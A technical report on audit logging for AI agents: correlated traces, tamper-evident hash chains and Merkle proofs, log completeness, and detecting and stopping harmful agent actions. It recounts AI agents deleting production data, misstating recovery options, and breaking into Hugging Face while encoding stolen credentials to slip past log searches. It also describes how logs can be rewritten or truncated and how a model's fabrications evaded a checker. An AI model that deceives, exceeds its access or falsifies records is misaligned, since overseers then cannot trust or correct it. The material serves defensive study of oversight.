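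An outsider, such as the operator of a website that an agent has damaged, may see only a network address, while the company that runs the model holds the records linking the agent to a customer account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting markers, known as canaries, to connect the two. An authorised party and the company can use these to trace an agent to the session and account that started it, without every agent having to register beforehand.

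### From separate records to one log

The agent's software should write one log entry before it sends a command and another when the result arrives. If the program crashes in between, an investigator will see an attempt without an outcome and know to check the database. If the software wrote only one entry at the end, the log would have no record of the command after such a crash.

Next, the correlation identifier has to travel with the work. Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines how one service passes it to another. The agent's software adds a line like this to its request:

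```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a1b2c3d4e5f6071-a1b2c3d4e5f60718-01
```

The 32 characters after the version number identify the trace, though the three records above show only the first eight. The next 16 characters identify the step that sent the request, and the recipient uses them as the parent of its own entry. The last two are flags, and the `01` here indicates that the sender may have recorded the step.

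The method works only if every service passes on the trace context. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each record their own model and tool calls in a separate log. The agents do not yet pass the trace context to each other, so somebody has to join the logs to follow a request from one agent to the next. Even if each of five services independently passes on the context in 95% of requests, it gets through all five in only 77% of requests.

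Trace Context also does not identify who is acting or under what authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that a record of a call may leave out the person's objective, the policy decision and the delegated authority. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes extra header lines for the acting party, the person it acts for and the delegation chain. The authorization server could instead put this information in the access token, which is safer because the agent cannot alter a signed token unnoticed.

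A collector then gathers the records and sends them to a common store. For this, many organisations use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software produces and exports such data. OpenTelemetry calls one timed step of a trace a span. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for model calls, agent starts, workflows and tool use, and specify common field names.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry marks *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as "Development", meaning later versions may break compatibility. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes five releases that changed the AI conventions. One replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, another added conventions for the Model Context Protocol, and a third split the span for starting an agent into two spans. According to TrueFoundry, which sells software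 for running AI models, the conventions now have their own repository but still have development status.

Changes to field names matter to an investigator, who may search records from several years at once. OpenTelemetry tells existing tools to keep producing the version of its naming conventions they already use unless the user opts in to the newest one. Two agents in the same company can therefore use different names for the same field on the same day. A search for only one of the names would miss the records that use the other, without any error message.

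A converter can translate both names into one. Mishra and Sharad go further and map every tool's operations to four basic verbs: read, write, share and invoke. One search can then cover a database, a file store and a chat service, but changing a column and deleting a table both become "write" unless the organisation adds a verb for deletion. The store should keep the original entry next to the converted one, so that a bad translation does not destroy evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one standard log format for all agents, which would avoid translation but would first have to be adopted.

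### Putting events in order

The database entry in the repair is timestamped two seconds before the agent's request because the database's clock and the agent's are not in sync.

If every clock is at most ε seconds from the true time, one event certainly came before another only when

t₂ − t₁ > 2ε

where t₁ and t₂ are the recorded times. In the email case by Zhao and colleagues, the authorization server recorded the approval at 10:02:11 and the agent recorded the sending at 10:02:14. With clocks accurate to one second, the gap of three seconds exceeds 2ε, so the approval came first. With an error of up to two seconds it does not, and the times alone cannot show that the firm followed its own rule about prior approval.

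References between records can establish their order without a clock. The database entry lists `call-12` as its parent, so it must have been written after the agent's software created that identifier. If a mail gateway recorded the approval's identifier as each email passed, its records could also show that the approval already existed. But the records of two sub-agents working in parallel don't refer to each other. If both sub-agents change the same table less time apart than the clock error, only the database's own sequence of changes can show which change came last.

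Once the order is settled, investigators can query the store about a whole task. For example, Mishra and Sharad suggest listing every resource that an agent and its sub-agents touched under one delegation and any delegations derived from it. If the engineer learns that a planted instruction misled the repair agent, she can use this search to find which tables to check. Mishra and Sharad also suggest looking for traces that contain several delegations, because an investigator who assumed that each trace involved only one permission would misread them.

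### Why sampling ruins an audit log

Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of traces. An engineer who wants to know whether a database has become slower learns almost as much from 1% of requests as from all of them, and storing the sample is far cheaper.

An audit usually concerns one particular event. If PocketOS's provider had kept a random 1% of traces, there would have been a 99% chance that it had no trace of the deletion. Some systems wait until a request ends and keep its trace if the request was slow or failed. That might not have helped either, because the deletion succeeded and the provider's systems handled it as an ordinary request.

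Sampling also means that a missing entry doesn't show that an event didn't happen. Suppose a support agent reads 500 customer records and the log keeps 1% of reads. About five entries remain, which is enough to estimate the total but not to identify and notify the other 495 customers whose records the agent opened. A sample also can't prove that a person approved every email, because that requires checking all of them, though a single email without an approval would disprove the claim if the record of approvals is complete.

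The agent's software may sample traces, choosing at the start of each one whether to record it, and the collector may discard traces later to save space. Many programs also use the last flag in the Trace Context line to decide whether to record their own steps, so one service's choice not to record a trace can stop all the others from recording it. A team can keep sampling for performance data if it sends authorization decisions and actions to the log by a separate route that ignores this flag.

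### Four kinds of audit record

The IETF has an early proposal for joining records across organisations, a draft that Kühlewind and Birkholz published in May 2026 and revised in September. It defines four kinds of record, all of which carry a shared correlation identifier.

| Record | What it captures | In the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals | The engineer's request and her answer to a confirmation on her phone |
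| Action | A call to a system, at the point where it takes effect | The change to `order_total` |
| Delegation | Who passed which authority to whom, and with what limits | The repair agent gives `log-search` ten minutes of read access |
| Authorization transition | A grant, extra approval, narrowing, revocation or expiry | Permission to alter the table starts at 09:00 and ends at 10:00 |

Their example is a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents departed from the request. The interaction record contains the user's request, and the handover records show where the requirement for a cheap flight was lost, if they include enough of the instructions. The draft's sample action record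 has the gap that Zhao and colleagues describe, since it shows that an agent created a calendar event but not when the event takes place or who is invited.

Authorization transition records log changes to an agent's permissions during a task, so an auditor can replay them to find out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment. The draft's samples show why this is useful, apparently by accident. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00 with permission to write to the calendar, but in another from the same trace, the user first grants that permission at 10:02. The samples are only illustrations, but in a real log an auditor would want to know how the agent got its permission two minutes early.

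The proposal has no official standing. Kühlewind requested a meeting on forming a working group, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but the IETF declined the request on 6 July.

### Separate recording or one central collector

Kühlewind and Birkholz want each party to record its own behaviour. The user's software records the request, the agent records its decisions and delegations, and each service records the calls it receives. No central observer has to see everything, and an auditor can use the shared identifiers to join the records later.

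This arrangement limits the damage if one of the writers is wrong, because the database's entry reflects the command that arrived, whatever the agent claims to have sent. The arrangement also suits tasks that cross organisations, since an airline is unlikely to send all its traffic through a booking agency's logging system. But it needs everyone to cooperate. In the May version, Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that they cannot solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

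Mishra and Sharad instead place a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway attaches the delegation to every call and writes all the records in one format. This design doesn't depend on each tool's maker adopting a standard, and the gateway can use a single clock. It addresses a problem that Otsuka and colleagues describe, in which calls through the Model Context Protocol leave entries scattered across individual tools' logs, with nothing to link them to the user's request.

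But a gateway records only what passes through it. If the repair agent finds the old administrator key and connects to the database directly, the gateway's log contains nothing unusual. Even when the agent uses the gateway, the log records the request and the reply, not the change itself. The database might report success and then undo the change, and only the database's own log would show this.

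Deciding who writes the records is separate from deciding where to store them. Within one company, services can write their own entries and send copies to a central store, which gives an investigator independent accounts and one place to search. A gateway can record activity for tools that keep poor logs. Between companies, separate recording is often the only realistic option, and someone still has to make sure the records fit together. The Singapore Consensus assigns that job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

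The September version adds an option for each agent to keep its own store and exchange records with the agents it deals with over their existing connection. This is simpler, but Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that it requires more trust, because whoever runs the agent also runs the store. Signatures and independent copies determine how far a log can protect against its own operator.

### Actions, prompts and explanations

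An action record can establish that the database changed a column at the agent's request, but not why the model proposed the change. Mishra and Sharad state that their system attributes actions without judging intent, so an action caused by a planted instruction looks like any other action under the same delegation.

The prompt and the rest of the model's context show what could have influenced the model. If a customer's order note contained an instruction to drop the column, the note is a likely cause. Its presence does not prove that it had an effect, however, because the context also contained the engineer's request, the tool descriptions and hundreds of log lines. An investigator can test the note's effect by running the model with and without it, many times each because the same input can produce different outputs. These runs need the original model version and settings, so the log should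 include them.

Some models write out their reasoning before they act. The Singapore Consensus recommends keeping this text, including plans that the agent rejected. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can in general reconstruct an agent's reasoning faithfully from the program's saved state, so the software has to capture it as it happens. A line such as "the administrator key in this file should work" can show a reviewer where to look next. But the model generates this text too, and it may not mention what determined the choice. Kühlewind and Birkholz add that some models do not expose their reasoning at all.

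Records of what people did have a similar limit. Zhao and colleagues note that a logged approval shows that someone using a particular account consented, but not what that person understood.

An agent's later explanation is weaker evidence than any of these. When asked to account for a deletion, a model produces new text based on the question and whatever remains in its context. The founder of PocketOS published one such explanation, which he called the agent's written confession. These explanations may be right and can suggest where to look, but they can also be wrong about plain facts, as Replit's agent was about whether Jason Lemkin could restore his data.

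## How a log is protected against alteration and omission

Suppose the repair agent drops a column of orders, and someone hides this by editing the log entry to show that the agent only read the column. An ordinary log file shows no trace of the edit. Kasselman and colleagues' draft therefore requires audit records to be tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect later changes. Tamper evidence does not prevent those changes, and it does not reveal that an entry was never written.

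### Chaining the entries

A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, || joins two texts end to end, and h₀ is an agreed starting value such as a row of zeros. The table shows a log with three entries and what happens when someone changes "dropped" to "read" in entry 2. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

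| Entry | Original text | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token issued to db-repair | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Column old_total dropped | b07c | 5e92 |
| 3 | Nightly job rerun | 91d4 | c83a |

A reviewer who recalculates the chain gets 5e92 for entry 2. The log has b07c, so the reviewer knows that something changed. If the editor also replaces b07c with 5e92, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the software calculated that entry's value, 91d4, from b07c.

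But the editor can also replace 91d4 with c83a and update the rest of the chain to match. The whole chain is then consistent, and a reviewer who has only the log cannot tell it from the original. The rewriting takes a computer little time, even for a long log.

The editor could also delete entries 2 and 3, which leaves a valid chain with one entry. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a biosecurity screening system for agents, points out that the beginning of any valid chain is itself a valid chain. A log with its end cut off therefore looks the same as one that was always shorter.

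If the hashes depend on a secret key, someone who can edit the log but does not have the key cannot recalculate them. However, the company that runs the log usually has both the key and the ability to edit. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that an operator of their own product with access to the database and the signing keys could rewrite past entries and sign them again, and that only someone with an earlier export could show that the entries had changed.

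### Checkpoints held by another party

A checkpoint is the latest hash and the number of entries, sent to someone who does not control the log. After entry 2, the company might send its auditor the message "2 entries, b07c". If someone later rewrites entry 2, the second hash will no longer match the auditor's copy, and if someone deletes it, the log will have fewer entries than the auditor's count.

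The checkpoint does not protect entry 3, which was added later. With hourly checkpoints, someone can alter or delete up to an hour of recent entries without contradicting anything the auditor has. A checkpoint also preserves any false entries already in the log.

Who holds the checkpoint matters more than how often the company sends one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing checkpoint hashes on a blockchain, notes that when an organisation runs its own append-only log, the auditor still has to trust that organisation. In the current release of *BioFirewall*, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it. The log's hash chain can therefore detect accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by the administrator. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system that keeps its log off the agent's machine,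 lets operators copy the latest hash to a public log or to storage that prevents deletion.

Some machines are offline too often to send regular checkpoints. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a method for devices such as electronic wallets, which contact a bank's computer only occasionally. The device and the trusted computer share a secret key at the start. The device uses the key to authenticate one entry, then replaces it with its hash and deletes the old key:

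Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

An intruder who takes over the device after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the intruder cannot forge replacements for the first 500 entries. The trusted computer has the first key and can recalculate the others. It also checks for a closing entry at the end of a finished log, and the intruder lacks the key to write one at an earlier position.

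Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who has taken over the device can make it write anything from then on, and that their method detects deletion but does not prevent it. Prevention would require a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also say that a device with a constant, reliable connection should send every entry to the trusted computer as it is created. Most agents that run in data centres have such a connection, so this simpler solution usually suits them better.

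### Merkle trees and short proofs

An auditor with a checkpoint at entry 1,000,000 may want to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. With a hash chain, the auditor has to recalculate every link from entry 3 onwards. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoid this with a form of Merkle tree. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. This is the tree for eight entries:

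```
                    root
              /              \
         h(1-4)              h(5-8)
        /      \            /      \
    h(1-2)   h(3-4)     h(5-6)   h(7-8)
     /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
    1    2   3    4     5    6   7    8
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the log's operator sends the auditor three hashes: the hash of entry 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get h(3-4). Combining that with h(1-2) gives h(1-4), and combining h(1-4) with h(5-8) gives the root. If this root matches the checkpoint, the log contained exactly this entry in this position.

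The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a tree of n entries has about log₂(n) levels. A proof for eight entries needs 3 hashes, and a proof for one million needs 20 (19.9 rounded up), or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. In Crosby and Wallach's test on a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

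The same tree can also prove that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the maximum number of hashes in this consistency proof as log₂(n), rounded up, plus one, where n is the number of entries in the log. For a million entries, the maximum is 21 hashes. An auditor can therefore keep only the latest root and ask for a proof each time the company sends a new root.

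Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for websites' certificates. A site's owner can watch the logs for certificates that she never requested. The logs make it likely that somebody will notice a false certificate, but they do not prevent anyone from issuing one.

The proofs protect a log only if someone asks for them. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log's operator can alter a new entry without risk if it knows that nobody will check that entry. A dishonest operator might also show one version of the log to the auditor and another to a customer, with valid proofs for both. The auditor and the customer can discover this only by comparing the roots they received. Laurie and colleagues leave that comparison out of their protocol, so its users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

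### Locked storage, receipts and attestation

Write-once storage stops anyone from overwriting or deleting an entry, at least until a set date, so it prevents tampering rather than only revealing it. But as Crosby and Wallach note in the slides for their talk, its security depends on the equipment working correctly. The auditor therefore has to trust the manufacturer or the cloud provider.

To get a transparency receipt, the writer signs a record and registers it with an outside service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns the receipt. The writer can then no longer deny that the record existed with that content. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes an architecture for this, usually known as SCITT. The IETF published it in June 2026. It is meant for tracing supply chains, but Kühlewind and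 Birkholz want to use it for agents' audit records as well.

Remote attestation provides evidence about the environment that produced a record, such as which program was running and how it was configured. The IETF's framework for it is called RATS. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat attestation and receipts as serving different purposes and allow a record to have both, one or neither.

| Mechanism | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
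|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | Do these entries still fit together? | Whether somebody rewrote or shortened the whole chain |
| Outside checkpoint | Does the log still match what it contained at the checkpoint? | Changes to later entries |
| Merkle inclusion proof | Is this entry in the log with this root? | Whether other people received a different root |
| Merkle consistency proof | Does the new log contain all of the old one? | Whether the old one was true |
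| Write-once storage | Can anyone overwrite this entry? | Whether the equipment works correctly |
| Transparency receipt (SCITT) | Did this record exist as claimed? | Whether its contents are true |
| Remote attestation (RATS) | Did the expected software, in a known configuration, produce this record? | Whether that software records everything |

### An intact log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has altered the recorded events, and it is complete if every relevant event was recorded. If the agent's software never writes an entry for the dropped column, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, the checkpoints still match, and every receipt is still genuine, because these mechanisms protect only entries that were written.

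*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a blockchain, but explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Kelsey similarly warned in a 2006 message that logs protected by cryptography are reliable only if the machine that keeps them records events honestly (quoted in Travis H., *Interesting bit of a quote*, 2006).

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a hash chain on the log of aider, a coding agent. They made aider's software write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs, the software left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification every time. A separate record of the traffic between the software and the model, kept where the software could not change it, exposed the false records in all 28 runs.

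The researchers also found an omission that nobody had staged. SWE-agent, a widely used research tool for coding tasks, normally accepts one tool call per model reply. If the model sent several, or one with an unacceptable argument, the software rejected the reply and requested another, but the log it saved contained neither the original reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

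The refused calls never ran, so their absence from SWE-agent's log concealed no damage. But a reviewer would want to know about an attempted deletion even if the software had refused it, and nothing in the log showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues noticed the gap only by comparing the log with their separate record. Attestation would not have revealed it, because they were running SWE-agent exactly as released. Of the 365 unaltered logs they compared, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

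Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a separate record. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 logs. A group of human readers identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% and wrongly flagged 5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85%, but it also flagged 42% of the originals. Omissions were harder to detect than alterations. Sonnet judged 7 of 14 logs with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 faithful logs to be unfaithful.

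Comparing the two records mechanically worked much better. The researchers' program looks for anything that is in one record but not the other, so it can find both omissions and invented content. With the rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals. The researchers then added exceptions that reduced the false alarms to one.

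They then gave a model the program's rules and asked it to produce a fabrication that the program would accept. All 65 of its attempts with new text failed, but 35 attempts that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the separate record, not how often. After a one-line correction to the program, all 50 further attempts failed.

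Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three had an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other 13 lacked even that. A language model classified the frameworks from their source code. A second model gave the same result for 15 of the 16, but the study's human reviewers did not check this question.

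An export can mislead people about its completeness even when every record in it is genuine. Oswal and Cadeddu let customers export part of their log and verify it independently. They report that a field describing the export's completeness once defaulted to a reassuring answer when the software could not tell whether the export was complete. They changed the field to mark the export as incomplete unless the software can establish otherwise.

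### What it takes to support a claim

Valid signatures in a log are not enough to prove a company's claim, such as "a person approves every external email". According to Zhao and colleagues, a claim is auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't specify these details.

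The auditor finds the claim contradicted if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy. The claim is supported if the records demonstrably cover every relevant action and show that each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

The paper's mathematical model divides the writers of records into two groups. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may leave actions out but never invents them. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot change their records.

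Suppose an agent sends emails a and b with approval and email c without it, and leaves c out of its log. The log is then identical to the one it would have written if it had never sent c. The claim that every email sent was approved is false in the first case and true in the second. An auditor who has only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

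Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions from this argument. The first is that an independent record must cover the agent's actions. If the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, the auditor cannot rule that action out and so cannot support the claim. In the example, a mail gateway would have recorded email c.

The approval must also be tied to the action's arguments, such as the recipient of an email. If an independent record of the approval omits the recipient, the auditor cannot rule out that the person approved a different email. The agent's own record is not enough to prove approval, because it could look the same if nobody had approved anything.

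The last condition is that the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity. Leaving out email c does not change the other entries' signatures or any checkpoint calculated from them, so everything verifies in both histories. This conclusion follows from the need for an independent record and is mainly useful as a warning to buyers who take "tamper-proof" to mean "complete".

The proofs establish only necessary conditions. For example, an independent gateway does not help if the agent can send email some other way. The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is also optimistic, since Dai and colleagues easily made an agent's software record a sentence that the model had not produced.

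### One email claim with five sets of evidence

In a law-firm case invented by Zhao and colleagues, the verdict depends on which records are available. They wrote the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the case illustrates the method but provides no evidence of how well it works in practice. They suggest testing the method by planting known violations and then deleting records, but have not done so.

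The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The auditor narrows this claim to emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before each such email goes out, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient. The relevant logs are those of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

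| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings. It may email any domain, and an approval step is switched on | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | For one email, all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded approval before sending | This email complied |
| C | For another, the agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window and the gateway recorded delivery, but the server's complete log has no matching grant | The March claim is contradicted |
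| D | For a third, the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The settings in state A show what the agent could do but don't show what it did in March. In state B, records from three separate writers support the finding for one email. None of the five states supports the whole claim, because the auditor would have to match every March delivery in the gateway's log to a grant in the same way and have evidence that that log is complete.

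In state C, a single email is enough to establish a violation. The user may well have clicked "confirm", but the policy requires a grant from the authorization server and there was none. This doesn't show whether the user meant to send the email. The finding also depends on the server's log being complete for the period when someone could have issued the grant. If the entries for that period had been lost, it would be impossible to tell whether the same email violated the policy, as in state D.

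A firm has an incentive to lose its records, because without them it can avoid a "contradicted" verdict. Zhao and colleagues partly address this by having the auditor report a lost log as a separate failure.

In state E, the valid signatures show only that the three supplied entries are authentic. Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint, so the firm could have rewritten the log before handing it over. A checkpoint would have ruled out later rewriting, but the agent could still have failed to record the fourth email. The gateway's record shows that this email was sent, but not who sent it.

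### Comparing the agent's log with a gateway's

A log signed by the agent contains details that no other system has, such as what the model read and which calls the agent's software refused to make. The signature prevents anyone without the key from forging entries. The company will find it hard to deny an entry recording that the agent dropped a column, but an entry recording that the agent only read the column is weak evidence, because the party under suspicion wrote it.

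A record written by a gateway or service is much better evidence of whether an action took place than the agent's own log. But it usually contains less about why the agent acted, and a record of messages can contain false information. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before it reached the model or the agent's log. Their record of the model's traffic contained the same false result. A record of the programs that ran on the machine included the test's exit code, which shows whether the test passed, and this revealed the false result in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

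The best evidence therefore usually comes from the system where the action takes effect, which is the database in the repair. If the company can keep only one independent record, it should be the database's log of changes, with the agent's signed log stored alongside to show what led to those changes.

How independent a record is also depends on whom the auditor suspects. An auditor can use the log of a gateway run by another team to catch an agent that omits actions from its own log, but not to catch a company that edits both logs. To detect that, the auditor needs a record outside the company's control. Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched their own record exactly.

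Neither kind of log can show an action that bypasses every recorded path, such as an unrecorded use of the old administrator key on a database that keeps no log. Zhao and colleagues accept that no record can prove such an action did not happen.

Limiting an agent's access can reduce the number of ways it can act without being recorded. Dai and colleagues ran agents in an isolated network whose only exit was the program that recorded traffic, and no outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. Isolating the agents was easier for coding tasks of at most seven minutes than it would be for an agent with access to a company's live systems.

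In "Certificate Transparency", Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject certificates that are missing from the public logs, which would give issuers a strong reason to record them all. A database could similarly refuse any command that arrives without a receipt from the log. The agent could then not drop a column through that database without a record of the command, though the receipt would not prove that the command had succeeded.

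## Reviewing the log and stopping an agent

A log limits damage only if a person or program reads it and stops the agent in time. The database can lose a column of orders even if it keeps a complete, unaltered record of the repair agent's commands.

### From the event to the stop

After a harmful action, its record has to reach the log and a detector has to notice it. Somebody then decides whether to stop the agent, revokes its credentials and makes sure that it has really stopped. The exposure is the time from the action to the stop, which is the sum of these delays:

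E = t(log) + t(detect) + t(decide) + t(revoke) + t(stop)

The table uses illustrative times for an agent that makes two calls a second.

| Delay | Time | Calls made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The record reaches the log | 30 seconds | 60 |
| A detector raises an alert | 5 minutes | 600 |
| Somebody decides to stop the agent | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| The revocation takes effect | 10 seconds | 20 |
| The agent's remaining work ends | 20 seconds | 40 |
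| Total | 21 minutes | 2,520 |

The decision takes most of the time here. A program that revoked access as soon as the alert appeared would cut the exposure to six minutes and 720 calls.

Detection can take longer than people expect. Google Cloud's *Understand rule detection delays* attributes the normal delay to how long records take to load, how often a rule runs and how long a period it examines. Bottlenecks at the systems that send the records can add to the delay. If a record or the information needed to interpret it arrives late, the rule may find the problem only when it runs again. These late alerts lengthen the mean time to detect, according to Google Cloud's *Understand rule replays and MTTD*.

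Revoking the repair agent's token stops its new commands, but a command the database has already started may finish. A sub-agent may have its own token, and any account the agent created will keep working until somebody deletes it.

### Which harms review can interrupt

Reviewing the log can explain a harm as sudden as the nine-second PocketOS deletion, or an email that has already gone out, but it comes too late to stop either. The owner can still use the log to see which passwords an agent read and replace them.

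Reviewing the log can interrupt harm that builds up over time. Suppose a support agent starts exporting 500 customer records at one a minute, and a rule treats the fiftieth read as suspicious. If the agent is stopped 21 minutes later, it gets 71 records instead of 500. At two records a second, it would read all 500 in just over four minutes, before the alert appears.

A built-in delay can give a reviewer time to prevent harm that would otherwise be immediate. If a bank holds a payment until the next morning, or a cloud provider keeps deleted data for 48 hours, as Railway now does, the reviewer has hours to cancel the payment or restore the data.

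### Ways of finding harmful actions

A fixed rule describes a suspicious event in advance, such as an agent creating an administrator account. It works quickly, and anyone can see why it raised an alert, but it misses events its author did not foresee. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys, because the agents had encoded the data.

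Another method compares each action with the approved task. The detector looks up the grant behind every call and raises an alert if there is none, or if the database refused the call because it was outside the grant. The repair agent's attempt to delete the customer table would trigger an alert immediately. But this method cannot detect a harmful action that the grant allows.

Some detectors look for unusual sequences of actions. The repair agent normally reads logs, changes a table and reruns a job. If it opens twenty configuration files and then contacts an unfamiliar address, each step may be allowed, but the sequence deserves attention. Unusual sequences are hard to identify because a new agent has no history to compare with, and even an established one may do the same task differently each time.

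A second model can review whether actions make sense for the task, which a fixed rule cannot do, but its judgment is uneven. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 records of the agents behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI. One of their analysis agents missed a large amount of data, another invented differences between two datasets, and a third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively.

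Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But many of the records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), and the investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they could not have covered the material without AI.

People can also check a random sample of actions, but this rarely finds rare events. If 10 of a million actions are harmful, someone who checks 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of seeing one of them. A sample is more useful for estimating how much the other methods miss, though it has to be large. If 3,000 randomly chosen actions are all harmless, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million, at 95% confidence.

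### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are right: 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.94%

More than 99% of the alerts are therefore false, even though the detector flags only one harmless action in a thousand. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Harmless actions are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones.

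At five minutes per alert, the company needs 84 hours of review a day, or more than ten people working eight-hour shifts. A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share of correct alerts to only 0.99%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.001% instead would raise the share to about 49%.

In early tests, Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 17% of actions that exceeded instructions. At those rates, about a million calls, ten of which exceeded instructions, would produce about 4,000 false alarms and 8.3 true ones, so only about 0.2% of alerts would be right. Anthropic built that reviewer to block actions before they happen, so a false alarm may make the agent retry instead of taking five minutes of a person's time.

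When alerts are ranked by consequence, people look first at actions that could do serious damage. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions delete data, move money or change permissions, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful actions. The detector's error rates stay the same.

| Group | True alerts | False alerts | Share right | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 high-consequence actions | 7.6 | 20 | 28% | 2.3 hours |
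| 980,000 other actions | 1.9 | 980 | 0.2% | 82 hours |

With the alerts ranked, one person can review the most important ones in a morning. The total workload stays the same unless the company checks only a sample of the rest, and then it will probably miss the other two harmful actions. Ranking can also put early warnings at the bottom of the list, because an agent that explores a network or reads a configuration file hasn't damaged anything yet.

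With a unified log, the company can also group alerts by task. Suppose the million actions belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 actions each, and all 10 harmful actions are in one task. If false alarms fall at random, only about 1.5 harmless tasks a day will have three or more, while the harmful task will have nine or ten alerts. A reviewer who looks only at tasks with at least three alerts will examine two or three a day. In practice there would be more, because an unusual but legitimate task can set off many false alarms at once. This method would also miss a task with only one harmful action, such as the deletion at PocketOS.

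### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

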